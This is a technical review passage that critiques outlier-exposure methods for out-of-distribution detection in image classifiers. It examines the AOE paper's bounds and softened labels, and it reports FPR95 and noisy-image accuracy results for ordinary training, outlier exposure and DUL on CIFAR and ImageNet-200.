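Uniform labels have q_a = q_b, so they shrink the gap more than any finite temperature does. For η = 1, uniform labels reduce the gap from 2 to 1.27, while T = 2 reduces it to 1.67. The proof assumes a small step that changes the logits directly, but a step in real training changes weights that all inputs share.

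This result concerns an outlier's logits, where a smaller gap usually increases Δ. In the example, the outlier's confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.72 with uniform labels, but only to 0.80 with softened labels. If the average ID confidence stays at 0.95, the margin is 0.23 with uniform labels and 0.15 with softened labels. Repeated steps on the outlier alone would eventually make its prediction uniform in both cases, because only a uniform prediction equals its own softened version.

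### The bounds in the AOE paper

The claim that uniform labels limit the margin therefore depends on another theorem, which gives an upper bound on Δ. Let μ_in and μ_out be the average gaps on ID and OOD inputs, and v² the variance of the gap on OOD inputs. Then

Δ ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−μ_in)) − g(μ_out) − ½·g(μ_out)·(1 − g(μ_out))·v² + R,

where g(μ) = 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−μ)) and R collects the remaining terms. The paper interprets this as a trade-off in which a moderate reduction of μ_out helps, but an excessive one increases the cost of the variance term. But uniform predictions on all outliers would make both μ_out and v zero. Apart from R, the bound then has its highest possible value for a given μ_in.

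The remainder R also has no stated bound. With ten classes and μ_out = 2, the theorem multiplies v² by 0.124, but the second-order expansion in the proof should give 0.012, so R has to account for the difference.

Uniform labels could still harm the model through the shared weights. Lowering the truck probability for a school bus may also lower it for real trucks, which would reduce μ_in. The analysis does not include this effect.

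An appendix presents a "generalization bound" for the softened labels. It bounds the average KL divergence between an outlier's true relationship to the ID classes, p*, and its softened label by

ln K − E[H(p*)] − C₁/T + C₂/T² + O(1/T³).

H is the entropy. C₁ is the average difference between the probability-weighted mean of the logits and their plain mean, and C₂ is half the average variance of the logits. The leading terms are smallest at T = 2C₂/C₁, which is about 1.19 for the logits 3, 1 and 0. The paper concludes that a finite temperature is better than uniform labels.

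However, the proof replaces p* with the network's own prediction plus small random noise. Without the noise, the divergence is zero at T = 1, where the label equals the prediction and the outlier has no effect on training. The bound therefore shows only that softened labels stay closer to what the network already predicts. It includes neither a sample size nor the risk on D_out.

### Experiments with softened labels

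Softened labels did improve detection in the paper's experiments. This table gives FPR95 in percent for ordinary training, outlier exposure and the version of AOE that learns the temperature and weights together:

| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.17 | 19.84 | 17.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.72 | 13.13 | 10.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.80 | 30.73 | 30.09 |
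| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.70 | 54.82 | 46.12 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.82 | 52.55 | 50.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.43 | 35.18 | 33.08 |

Outlier exposure with uniform labels had a lower FPR95 than ordinary training in every row, so by this measure uniform labels limited the benefit of the outliers but did not make the model worse. The abstract reports slightly larger improvements for AOE because it uses the better of two versions in each case.

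For CIFAR-100, most of the 8.7-point improvement on far-OOD data came from images of house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 51.84% to 24.72%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points across runs. It fell by less than 4 points on the other three far-OOD datasets. With a WideResNet instead of a ResNet-18, the average improvement on far-OOD data was only 1.3 points.

An ablation used random soft labels, which contain no information about which ID classes an outlier resembles, to test whether that information matters. On CIFAR-100, these labels still lowered far-OOD FPR95 to 50.19%, a reduction about half as large as AOE's. On CIFAR-10, they did slightly worse than uniform labels on far-OOD data. Preserving class relationships may therefore help, but it does not seem to explain all of AOE's improvement.

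### Lower accuracy on shifted inputs

Outlier exposure can make a model less accurate under covariate shift, which changes how inputs look without changing their correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using λ = 0.5 and outliers from TIN-597, a set of downsized images from 597 ImageNet classes. The test data were images of the same classes as CIFAR-10 from two other datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. Averaged over three runs, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these datasets, even though it improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes.

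The choice of outliers may have made the loss larger. The outliers, STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 are all ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to be uncertain about anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet picture. This would not explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found a similar loss on test images with added Gaussian noise. The table compares ordinary training, outlier exposure and their own method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL). For both CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from a shrunken version of ImageNet. All figures are in percent:

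| ID data | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 80.99 | 55.95 | 74.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 80.21 | 45.48 | 22.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 81.30 | 56.27 | 12.49 |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary | 85.15 | 74.84 | 58.23 |
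| ImageNet-200 | Outlier exposure | 84.92 | 74.75 | 53.62 |
| ImageNet-200 | DUL | 85.65 | 75.59 | 49.14 |

Accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 80.51% when TIN-597 supplied the outliers instead, so how much accuracy drops depends on the outliers. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure barely reduced accuracy, but it also improved detection much less.

Another experiment varied the penalty weight λ on CIFAR-10. A weight of 0.0005 lowered FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36% but raised the error on noisy images from 9.55% to 13.58%. A weight of 0.5 lowered FPR95 only slightly further, to 5.60%, and raised the error to 18.53%. The smaller weight therefore achieved most of the reduction in FPR95 with less than half of the increase in error.

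### Why a bound on detection risk misses this cost

The bounds on R_in + λR_out do not apply to noisy photographs of cats, because these come from a different distribution, D_cov. In the CIFAR-10 results above, outlier exposure barely changed clean accuracy and greatly improved detection, but accuracy on noisy images fell by 15 points. Someone choosing a network based only on D_in and D_out would pick the one trained with outliers, and more examples from those distributions would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

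A guarantee for D_cov needs its own assumption. If each shifted input keeps its original label, the earlier Wasserstein argument gives

R_cov ≤ R_in + L·W(D_cov, D_in),

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the classification loss. Outlier exposure can increase L. Suppose a network with ten classes gives a cat picture a probability of 0.99 for its class and gives an outlier at distance r a uniform prediction. Between the two, the loss for the label "cat" rises from 0.01 to 2.30, so L is at least 2.29/r. Outliers closer to the ID data can therefore weaken the guarantee for shifted inputs.

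Zhang and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the classification loss under covariate shift:

R_cov(f) ≥ C − √2·(average excess penalty on D_out)^(1/2) − 2d(D_cov, D_out).

The excess penalty is the outlier exposure penalty minus ln K, and C depends on the hypothesis class and the two distributions. The disagreement between two classifiers is the total variation distance between their predicted class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. The distance d is the maximum, over all pairs of classifiers in the hypothesis class, of their disagreement on D_cov minus their disagreement on D_out.

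In a simpler version of the argument, suppose there are ten classes, the hypothesis class contains the uniform predictor, and d is 0.1. If a network's predictions are on average 0.05 from uniform on D_out, they can be on average at most 0.15 from uniform on D_cov. The average probability of the correct class is then at most 0.25, so the average loss is at least ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

A high loss does not necessarily mean low accuracy, since a prediction that puts 0.25 on the correct class and about 0.083 on each of the others is still correct. The bound also depends on d being small, which Zhang and colleagues justify by noting that some OOD inputs closely resemble ID and shifted inputs. But if the model class contains a network that is certain on all of D_cov and uniform on all of D_out, d is at least 0.9 and the simpler argument gives no useful limit. The theorem explains a conflict for model classes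 that cannot treat the two groups differently, but it does not show that the conflict is unavoidable.

### Replies from defenders of outlier training

Zhang and colleagues avoid the conflict by using separate measures for classification and detection. Their network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities. With three classes, the parameters (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both give average probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the second distribution is much more spread out. The classifier uses the average, while the detector uses the spread. Their method, DUL, trains the network to increase the spread on outliers while keeping the average probabilities close to their previous values.

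In the experiments, DUL matched or slightly exceeded ordinary training on noisy images and detected OOD inputs far better. Adding DUL's constraint to ordinary outlier exposure worked less well. Accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images recovered to 87.41%, but FPR95 rose from 6.63% to 29.56%, because outlier exposure pushes the model to flatten the same predictions that the constraint preserves. With the energy loss, the constraint raised accuracy from 79.03% to 87.45%, and FPR95 rose only from 3.61% to 6.17%. Much of the harm therefore comes from how the network represents uncertainty, rather than from training on outliers.

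Researchers also disagree about which shifted inputs a classifier should accept. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that many applications need correct predictions on noisy images or scans from a different hospital, not a warning. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) replies that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task invalid, and that a detector should reject inputs outside the classifier's reliable operating conditions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) takes a middle position and argues that a classifier should ideally be robust to covariate shift but also detect it, because accuracy usually falls.

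The practical harm depends on whether the detector rejects the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If it rejects a misclassified noisy photograph and a person examines it, the mistake takes only that person's time. If it accepts the photograph, the system makes an error. FPR95 and clean accuracy do not measure how often either happens, so a test for this harm needs labelled shifted images, the share of them that the detector accepts, and the classifier's accuracy on the accepted images.
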